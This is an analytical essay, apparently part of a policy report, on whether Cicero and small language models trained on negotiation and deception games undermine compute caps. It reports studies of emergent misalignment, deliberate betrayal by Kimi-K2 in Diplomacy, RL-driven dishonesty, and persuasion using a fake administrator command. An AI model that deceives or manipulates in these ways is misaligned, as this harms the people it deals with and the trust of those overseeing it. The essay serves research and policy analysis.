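Cicero is not dangerous, but the argument against compute limits could still succeed if behaviour like Cicero's develops into something dangerous. Four things might carry over from a game to the wider world: the trained program, the method its developers used, a general skill that a language model picks up by playing, and a disposition such as deceitfulness. Cicero can't do anything outside Diplomacy, and its method works elsewhere only if developers can supply what the game already provided. Playing games does make language models somewhat better at other tasks, and training on a narrow task sometimes changes their behaviour on many others, but those models were already general before that training.

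### The trained program

Cicero's planner can represent only Diplomacy positions and orders, so if someone asked Cicero to buy a used car, it couldn't even compare an offer of $8,000 with one of $9,000.

The dialogue model could still produce sentences about cars, because it began as a general language model. But Bakhtin and colleagues trained it to write from a fixed set of inputs: the conversation, the board, recent orders, the player's rating, details such as the time since the last message, and an intent. Without a Diplomacy position there is no intent, so nothing would steer the model's sentences towards a lower price. It could only predict what a webDiplomacy player might type next.

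Extending Cicero was hard even within Diplomacy. Its developers considered intents that covered other players' moves or the tone of a message, but these would have been harder to label in the training data and harder for the planner to choose. They might also have put the dialogue model in situations it had not learned to handle. DORA, a self-play program, needed separate training to play the two-player version of the game.

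### The method in a new domain

Besides the simulator, score and human records that Diplomacy provided, Cicero's planner needed a formal language of moves. A manufacturer negotiating a contract with a parts supplier has some of these:

| Requirement | In Diplomacy | In supplier negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language of moves | Orders to units | Available: a list of contract terms |
| Score | Share of supply centres | Partly available: the firm must put a number on each term |
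| Simulator | The rules of the game | Available for the bargaining procedure, missing for the supplier's reactions and for what happens after signing |
| Human records | 125,261 games | Mostly missing: firms rarely record offers, messages and results together |

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, built a training environment of this kind. Their language models act as sellers and bargain over contracts with 7 to 10 terms. On each turn the seller writes two or three sentences and one formal action, which either changes some terms or accepts the deal. A program keeps a running list of the terms proposed so far, with the latest proposal for each. Each side values a contract x by

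U(x) = Σ w_k × φ_k(x)

where φ_k(x) is how favourable term k is to that side and w_k is how much that side cares about it. If the seller puts 0.8 of its weight on price and 0.2 on delivery, and the buyer does the reverse, each can get 0.8 by giving way on the term it cares about less. Splitting both terms down the middle would give each only 0.5.

A real manufacturer could write down such weights, though some of what it wants, such as priority during a shortage, is hard to express as a contract term. The value of walking away is also a problem. Tabacof and Joglekar scored the seller −0.3 for reaching no deal, which is worse than the worst possible contract. That keeps training simple, but a firm with three other suppliers should often refuse a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made its negotiators too eager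 to close deals.

The other party in a negotiation is harder to replace than the score. Lacking a simulator and human records, Tabacof and Joglekar used two of OpenAI's large models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, as buyers during training. This was practical, but the experiment included no human negotiators, and a seller may learn how particular models tend to behave. One small seller, trained at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), gained mostly against the test buyer from the same model family as the training buyers. The small seller also benefits from the enormous amount of compute used to create the models it practiced against, which is not counted in its own total.

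The gains from training varied with model size. At the same learning rate, training raised the score of a 2.3-billion-parameter model by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero, and that of a 31-billion-parameter model by 0.078. In comparisons early in training, tripling the learning rate helped models of every size, so some of the small models' apparent weakness came from the settings. As a seller, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601 after training, above the 0.515 of Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 5, but it had already scored 0.525 without the training. On used-car sales, which the researchers had kept out of training, only two of eight gains were clearly different from zero.

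Other experiments show skill carrying over to similar settings. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters scored 0.408 against a strong seller it had not faced before, while the untrained version scored −0.274. The task was the same as in training. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) is closer to Cicero's design, since its model estimates the partner's priorities, selects an intent and then writes a message. The estimates carried over to another bargaining task, but the paper claims this only for tasks where the partner's priorities fit a short list of possible rankings.

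In the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained, a single language model learns both what to offer and how to say it, with no separate planner. So the part of Cicero's method that has spread most easily is the general idea of scored practice against simulated partners. Developers have applied it to models whose earlier training already covered concepts such as warranties and delivery dates.

### From game search to reasoning models

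Cicero's training belongs to a line of research much older than today's language models. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces self-play from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Bakhtin and colleagues compare Cicero's self-play to that of ReBeL and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. On each turn of a practice game, Cicero's planner searches for better orders than its network suggests, and training then moves the network towards the planner's choices. This improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

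Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers improved them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. As in a board game, the model learns from whether it got the right result, so a person doesn't need to demonstrate every step. This shared principle is not evidence that any part of Cicero went into these models.

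*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) links game play to other tasks more directly. It turned game search into training texts that set out the alternative moves in a position, ranked by value, and their consequences. After a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on these texts, its win rate on games outside the training set rose from 15 to 45 per cent, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The benefit depended on the model being trained, because some models could not turn the ranked alternatives into good decisions.

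When the goal was to win the game, search and self-play worked in narrow programs long before anyone combined them with language models. Researchers trying to improve reasoning outside the game have started from pretrained language models. These need to be general, but it is less clear that they need to be large. DeepSeek's developers warned that reinforcement learning on a small model might not even match training it on a larger model's answers, and Tabacof and Joglekar consider their own result at 2.3 billion parameters consistent with that warning. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), which used self-play on the hidden-role game Werewolf, reports that models that are too small lose track of long conversations or repeat what other players said. Yet many of the successful experiments used models with only 4 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, such a model would need about 42 trillion tokens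 of training text to reach the strictest cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Language models trained on games

Liu and colleagues trained language models on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. One model played both sides of each game and received a reward only at the end. Training lasted 400 steps on eight H100 chips, half the number that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which appeared in training. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

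| Starting model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models that gained 8 points or more were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two had already received further training, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

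To see what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in the games and in the mathematics answers. Case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the game records late in training and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the game records but 28 per cent of the mathematics solutions, where fewer problems call for them. Practising against an opponent that moved at random did not help, and models that practised against a fixed opponent stopped improving once they had learned to exploit it.

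*Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up, also got its best results on most benchmarks by training on several games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 4 billion parameters on 100 games, mostly puzzles, arcade games and navigation tasks. Its accuracy on a separate set of reasoning problems rose from 56.0 to 63.5 per cent. The same amount of training on mathematics problems instead raised it to 62.3 per cent, and on programming problems to 59.0 per cent. Tests on competition mathematics and on repairing real software were inconclusive. Since these games did not involve bargaining with or misleading anyone, the improvement is evidence that games are useful as general training, but only weak evidence about strategic skill.

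Hidden-role games are closer to Diplomacy. In Werewolf, for example, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest must identify them through discussion and votes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three such games and tested it on three others. The model first imitated the turns of stronger models that had won, then learned from wins and losses against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model:

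| Stage of training | Win rate on the three trained games | Win rate on the three other games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation and 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Imitation and 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation taught the model to play the games it trained on but almost nothing that helped with new ones. Reinforcement learning did improve its results on new games, but much of that gain disappeared with further training. The main run's 54.4 per cent is also a favourable figure, because the researchers chose the training stage that did best on the new games. A repeat of the whole run had fallen back to 38.1 per cent by the same stage, and ten shorter runs averaged 45.8 per cent. A fair estimate of the gain over imitation is therefore around 6 percentage points, less than half the gain in the main run.

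The gains from training carried over to a new opponent in only one of the game's two roles. When the trained model had to find the hidden players, its win rate against an opponent it had never played rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent. When it had to stay hidden, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against Gemma from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent but left its win rate against the new opponent unchanged at 37.5 per cent. The model had learned to deceive Gemma, but that skill did not carry over, which is awkward for the argument from Cicero.

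Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had less success when wins and losses were the only reward. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on six hidden-role games. The average reward on Werewolf rose to about 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38, and the models showed little lasting improvement on several other games. The models learned more when the researchers rewarded a specific skill. One with 7 billion parameters went from 55 to 78 per cent accuracy at identifying each player's team in Avalon. He and colleagues may have had more success because their models learned a reasonable way of playing by imitation before being trained on wins and losses.

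Training on one negotiation task improves performance on some others but not all. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained six versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on a different task, such as haggling over prices, dividing items or scheduling meetings, and tested each version on all six tasks. Training on one task improved performance on tasks with a similar structure, and training on a broad negotiation with many issues helped with nearly everything. Training on tasks unlike the others brought no improvement elsewhere. A single model that combined the six versions averaged 0.627 across the tasks, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613, but its training had covered all six.

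Other tests showed even narrower learning. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), reinforcement learning improved small models' answers to questions that require working out what other people believe, but only when the questions were structured like those in training. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a small model that beat one with 7 billion parameters at a game based on *Among Us*. The small model's skill held up when the researchers changed the layout, the tasks and the number of players, but these are all changes to the same game.

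### New ability or better use of old ability

Some of these gains probably come from helping a model use what it already knew. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program playing at random won 24.5 per cent. A model that has read about tic-tac-toe should be able to beat random play, so it was probably failing to apply its knowledge or to give its moves in the right form. An instruction-tuned model with no game training averaged 57.6 per cent over six games, close to the game-trained model's 59.5 per cent. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to produce much of the same gain, which would also explain why self-play added so little to models that had already had further training.

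Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied mathematics training instead of games. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, and grouped the answers by solution strategy. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. This suggests that training mostly led the model to use some of its existing strategies more often.

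However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may be new abilities, but 16 answers are too few to tell. A strategy that the original model used 2 per cent of the time would have a 72 per cent chance (0.98^16) of not appearing in 16 answers.

Allowing a model many more attempts gives a better idea of what it can do at all. On many benchmarks, especially in mathematics, the trained model was right on its first attempt more often than the original model but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that even this sort of increase can come from making rare strategies more common, without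 adding new ones.

Even if training only made a model more consistent, it could still matter for safety by turning a harmless agent into a capable one. An agent that needs to get 100 steps right in a row will succeed about 37 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and almost never if each is 90 per cent reliable. But the model must already have the underlying ability, which in these models comes from pretraining on general text, the expensive part that compute limits cover.

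### Whether deceitfulness spreads

A disposition might carry over even where skill does not. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. The rate of such answers was about 20 per cent on eight questions chosen to show the effect and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

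Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. In one test, the models had to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

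Most of the open models did not react this way. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. The misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, the researchers could have stopped training early enough to avoid it and still had a model that had learned at least 90 per cent of the programming task.

Other training data produce the effect in smaller models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice restored the model's behaviour, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Medical advice seems more potent than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which training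 on harmful medical advice misaligned about 42 per cent of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers, but at most 9 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model's. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 per cent on unrelated prompts after training on medical, financial or sports material.

The effect can also be hard to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. They passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the instructions put them in a programming context.

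Emergent misalignment requires a model that is already general, because a model's answers about friendship or power can only get worse if it could already answer such questions. The evidence also suggests that narrow training disturbs something already present in the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that behaved best before the training deteriorated most, although this may partly reflect a general sensitivity to further training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

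Cicero's planner only plays Diplomacy, so it has no other behaviour that deception could spread to. Its dialogue model began as a general model, so training on Diplomacy messages could in principle have changed how it wrote about other subjects. But it is a poor candidate for this effect because it had only 2.7 billion parameters, had never been trained to be a well-behaved assistant, and was trained on Meta's labels to match its words to a plan.

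Competition can make general models more deceptive at the task they are trained on. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made bargaining models more dishonest without any specific reward for deceiving. In both studies, however, the deception occurred in the kind of task the researchers were rewarding.

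He and colleagues tested whether deception learned in games spreads to other tasks. They gave their game-trained model conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. The untrained model told outright lies in 62 per cent of them. This fell to 47 per cent after imitation and 31 per cent after 240 rounds of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, partial lies, such as evasions and omissions, rose from 27 to 45 per cent, while the share of truthful answers hardly changed. In the games, the model had similarly shifted from false statements that others could check towards accusations they could not. A habit of deception therefore carried over from the games, but it changed how the model deceived more than how often.

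A model's deceitfulness may vary with the situation, rather than being a fixed quantity that training raises or lowers. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7 per cent of trials of one game and 15.3 per cent of trials of another. A model's record in a single game, including Diplomacy, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a different situation.

### What would show transfer to general agency

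To support the claim that narrow strategic skill grows into dangerous agency, researchers would have to train a model below the cap, train it further only on strategic games, and find that it could then carry out long, unfamiliar tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or raising money. Before the game training, the model would have to fail at those tasks even with many attempts. Otherwise, the games might only have made it more consistent. A copy given the same amount of extra training on something else would have to improve less. The result would also have to hold over several training runs, because a single run can mislead, as the repeat by He and colleagues shows.

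None of the experiments described here comes close to that. The nearest may be a 2025 study that Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite, in which practice at the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris improved a language model's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. That is a small step from games towards acting in the world, and neither game involves negotiation. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested their own model on the more demanding task of repairing real software, they could not tell whether the games had helped.

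Researchers can't test whether skill carries over in a system like Cicero, because the program can't accept tasks from outside its game. The claim that skill carries over has somewhat more support for small general-purpose models, which can pick up useful habits from a few days of play on a handful of chips. Training on that scale would barely count toward a compute cap, so the cap's effect depends on how capable a model can become in pretraining before it reaches the cap.

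## Strategic deception in small general-purpose models

Cicero can't become a general agent, but developers can train general-purpose language models with little enough compute to stay under some of the caps. If such a model could plan against people and mislead them, critics of compute limits would no longer have to show that skill at a board game carries over to other tasks. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that small general-purpose models can play negotiation and deception games without special training, though often not well, and that their deception rarely achieves much. Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, which is a more serious problem for a fixed cap.

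### Diplomacy without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations. The software describes the board in text, listing each unit's neighbouring regions, nearest enemies and legal moves. The model keeps a private diary and rates every other player on a scale from enemy to ally. The system has no separate planner like Cicero's, so a single network must evaluate the position, write the messages and choose the orders.

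For the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The players had three rounds of negotiation before moving, and the games stopped in 1925. The score was

score = years survived + supply centres + years remaining after an outright win

With years counted from 1900, a model that survived to the end without winning scored 25 plus its supply centres. These are some of the results:

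| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not published | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | About 1 trillion | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 24 billion | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better. Assuming Gemma-3-12B survived every game, it finished with an average of 4.4 supply centres. France starts with three, and an equal share of the board is just under five. So the smallest model roughly kept pace with its opponents, but they were also small and had no training in Diplomacy. None of the models played against people, so these scores can't be compared with Cicero's.

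Many of the small models' failures were basic. Mistral-Small told its units to stay where they were in 59 per cent of its orders, which wastes most of a turn. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to strongly emphasise attacking, the figure fell to 24 per cent. With the rewritten instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. This improvement took no training compute, so a test with plain instructions can understate what a small model can do.

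### Broken promises

To measure deception, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the promises in a model's messages and judge whether that model's next orders kept them. They tested four models in eight games each. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Mistral-Small broke about 46 per cent, when its rates for different kinds of promise are weighted by how often it made each kind. Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between model size and broken promises, but four models are too few to reveal one.

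These rates reflect incompetence as well as deceit. Mistral-Small broke 76 per cent of its promises to support another player's units but only 23 per cent of its promises to stay neutral. Weaker models seldom manage to write a valid support order, but they can usually stay neutral by doing nothing. A model that leaves most of its units in place will therefore keep many promises of neutrality and break many promises of support, whatever it intended. GPT-4o's judging was also imperfect, as its verdicts agreed with one another 84 per cent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

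The diaries give better evidence of deliberate betrayal. In one game, Kimi-K2 demanded that Italy withdraw two armies and let a French army into Tuscany, and Italy complied. Kimi-K2 later wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany threatened Italy and could disrupt its southern territory by moving to Rome, and Kimi-K2 invaded. The breach was deliberate, although the diary entry doesn't show that Kimi-K2 planned it when it made the agreement. But Kimi-K2 has about a trillion parameters, so this isn't deception by a small model.

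A separate experiment tested persuasion by having one model play Turkey, which every other player regarded as an enemy, and try to improve those relationships using an assigned method. Copies of Mistral-Small played the other countries. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, and a fake administrator's command produced the largest shifts. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the smaller persuaders, achieved little without the fake command. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a small model's susceptibility to deception than of its ability to deceive.

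### Among Us, Werewolf and Mafia

In the game *Among Us*, one or more impostors secretly kill the other players, called crewmates, who meet to discuss whom to throw out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games with 18 language models and rated each model separately for its wins as an impostor and as a crewmate. Models trained to reason step by step did much better as impostors, while small models were about as good as the leading ones at finding impostors. In a separate match of 400 games, Llama-3.3-70B won more often as an impostor, and the much smaller Phi-4 won more often as a crewmate.

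This looks like evidence that deception improves with capability faster than detection does. *WOLF* (2025) likewise cites the MASK benchmark as finding that larger models conceal lies more effectively. But an impostor can win by killing efficiently and staying out of sight, without changing anyone's mind.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured beliefs directly. Before and after each meeting, the software asked every player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. The experiment covered 8,718 games and 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. These are some of the results from games in which copies of one model played every role:

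| Model | Accuracy at identifying impostors | Rise in suspicion of the impostor during a meeting | Games won by impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.761 | 0.023 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.816 | 0.097 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.048 | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.854 | 0.167 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.112 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.020 | 37% |

With all 21 models, crewmates were on average more suspicious of the impostor after meetings than before. Llama-3.2-3B had the most successful impostors, but only because they faced the worst crewmates. When different models played each other, a model's impostor rating correlated less with its ability to lower suspicion (0.22) than with a measure that combined kills and survival (0.47). Among open models, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's impostor ratings, which are also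 based on wins, probably reflect general skill at the role more than skill at lying.

Mirakhor's results may still understate how well the models can deceive. Crewmates share true evidence in meetings, so suspicion can rise even when an impostor's lies limit the increase, and there was no silent impostor for comparison. The software also rejected any statement that placed the speaker in a room it had not visited. This kept crewmates from inventing evidence but also kept impostors from using the simplest false alibi.

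*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) also found little successful lying in 1,100 games of *Among Us* run with Meta's Llama 3.2. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely said anything plainly false. They became more deceptive under pressure, but this was not reliably associated with winning.

Part of the reason may be that developers train chatbots to be truthful. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organizers and participants of a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, notes that several teams had trouble getting their models to lie in Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game. This offers limited reassurance about open models, since anyone with the parameters can train away the reluctance to lie.

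The competition also showed that a small model can be a strong strategist. Three other games involved dividing troops between battlefields, choosing whether to cooperate after a discussion, and giving word clues. A version of Qwen3-8B that one team had trained on these games won the division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. It also won the division with no size limit, ahead of an entry that used GPT-5 without extra training. The Secret Mafia rankings are much less informative. The top small model made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, so it may have won largely by avoiding mistakes.

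Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash took the top places in Werewolf on Game Arena, a public testing site, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google has not published the size of either model, so we can't tell how their results bear on a compute limit.

### Small models and the limits

Some small models are above the strictest cap, because developers now train them on enormous amounts of text. Applying the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) to the token counts that developers have published gives these estimates:

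| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

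All six took more than 10^22 FLOP to train, the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, and less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. The strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, would have allowed the first four and prohibited the other two. Mistral has not published a training token count for Mistral-Small-3.2, but a model of that size crosses 10^24 FLOP at about 7 trillion tokens.

Gemma-3-12B, which came last in the Diplomacy comparison, is just below the strictest cap of 10^24 FLOP. Training it took roughly 40 times as much compute as the best guess for Cicero. Llama-3.3-70B, which did far better, is well above that cap. The cap would therefore have blocked the strongest Diplomacy players with known compute, at least with the training methods of 2024 and 2025. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have blocked none of the models in the table.

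### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, through better model designs, training methods or data. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today, the limit is C, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the capability drops below the limit after

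t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln r years

For a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP and a cap of 10^24, t is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, at the slow rate. At the fast rate it is ln 10 / ln 60, or about 7 months. The table adds two larger drops and an intermediate rate of ten times a year, chosen for illustration:

| Fall in the compute needed | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
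| 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The second row is the most worrying for supporters of caps. If the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 took about 10^26 FLOP to train, a developer could build similar agents under the strictest cap within one to four years. The third row concerns hidden training, since the hardware that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Barnett warns that if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

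Estimates of the rate differ so much partly because some researchers measure how accurately models predict text, while others measure scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. Training a model further to follow instructions or to reason can raise its test scores a great deal without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so estimates based on test scores tend to be higher. Those estimates can also be inflated because a developer may train a small model on questions much like those in the test.

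The choice of models also affects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about five times the compute used for the Llama model. The models came out about seven months apart, so this pair alone suggests a roughly 15-fold fall per year. But Falcon was inefficient for its time and Llama-3 was efficient. An estimate that compares the first model to reach a score with the later model that reached it with the least compute will often pick such pairs.

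Matching an existing ability is also usually easier than achieving a new one. Later developers know the ability is possible, can choose training data to produce it, and can train on the outputs of a model that already has it. A cap has to keep existing capabilities from becoming available below it, so the faster estimates are more relevant to how long it will work than the average pace of research. An estimate of sixty times a year may still be too high, especially if it leaves out the compute spent on models whose outputs the newer ones were trained on.

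Regulators could lower the cap to keep up, but it would soon reach systems they did not mean to prohibit. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold each year would reach Cicero's estimated 2 × 10^22 in about three and a half years. If it fell 60-fold each year, it would get there in under 12 months. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training algorithms to slow this process.

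### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the word the writer chose. The student can therefore use what the teacher has already learned to reach a given level of ability with less training.

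Two entries in the MINDGAMES competition show how much agents can gain by learning from other models. One team used language models to teach a network with only 6.8 million parameters, and the network won 78 per cent of its matches in a game about dividing troops between battlefields. Another team's Secret Mafia agent won 16.7 per cent of its games before the team trained it on records from a stronger model, and 45 per cent afterwards.

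Training a small model on a larger model's output doesn't pass on all of the larger model's abilities, however. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. In Mirakhor's *Among Us* games, this version did no better than the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at identifying impostors (0.777 against 0.786), and its crewmates won about as often. R1's reasoning was mostly about problems such as mathematics and programming, so training on it may have taught the smaller model little about judging other players.

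A student's own FLOP understates what went into it because the total leaves out the teacher. Aguirre would correct for this by adding the larger model's compute to that of the smaller one. Llama-3.2-3B shows how much difference the rule makes. Meta created it by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model and then training it partly on the predictions of that model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The combined figure is

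1.7 × 10^23 + 7.2 × 10^23 + 6.3 × 10^24 ≈ 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 40 times the student's own compute and well above the strictest cap.

Aguirre's rule closes an obvious loophole, but it is hard to apply. A teacher model's outputs are text, which a developer can copy or buy without its own chip records showing it. Ordinary web pages also contain a growing amount of text written by language models. If any use of such text counted, almost every new model would have the compute of several large ones added to its total. Counting only deliberate distillation would require inspectors to establish where the training data came from.

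Distillation is also less of a threat to a cap than it appears from the small amount of compute used to train student models. It needs a teacher that already has the capability, and a cap that works prevents anyone from training stronger teachers. Existing models could still serve as teachers, because Barnett's plan would let people keep running them on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If that is right, distilling them would spread their present abilities to smaller models but would not by itself produce the far more capable systems that the cap is meant to prevent. Distillation becomes a much bigger problem if governments impose a cap only after a catastrophically dangerous model exists.

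### More computation at run time

A limit on training compute also doesn't cover extra computation at run time, but in deception games, how much that computation helps a player depends on which other players have it. Mirakhor tested three models with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, all three were slightly better at identifying impostors, and suspicion of the impostor rose more during meetings. Crewmates and impostors both had the extra computation, and it seems to have helped the crewmates more.

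Models can also improve by keeping notes. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, built up a list of deception strategies by writing down lessons from its own games, without any change to its parameters. Barnett says that if extra computation at run time made permitted models dangerous, inspectors might have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. This would be easier if dangerous uses needed large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

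### Whether this challenge depends on Cicero

The challenge from small general-purpose models depends on how much general ability a developer can get from a given amount of compute. Meta's Cicero provides almost no evidence about that because it has no general ability. The estimates of algorithmic progress and the evidence on distillation come from other models, so the challenge does not depend on Cicero.

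Cicero is an early example of a modest language model that performed well because its developers surrounded it with other components. Similarly, better instructions turn Devstral-Small from a poor Diplomacy player into a frequent winner. But the newer experiments show this effect directly, in models that can also do other things.

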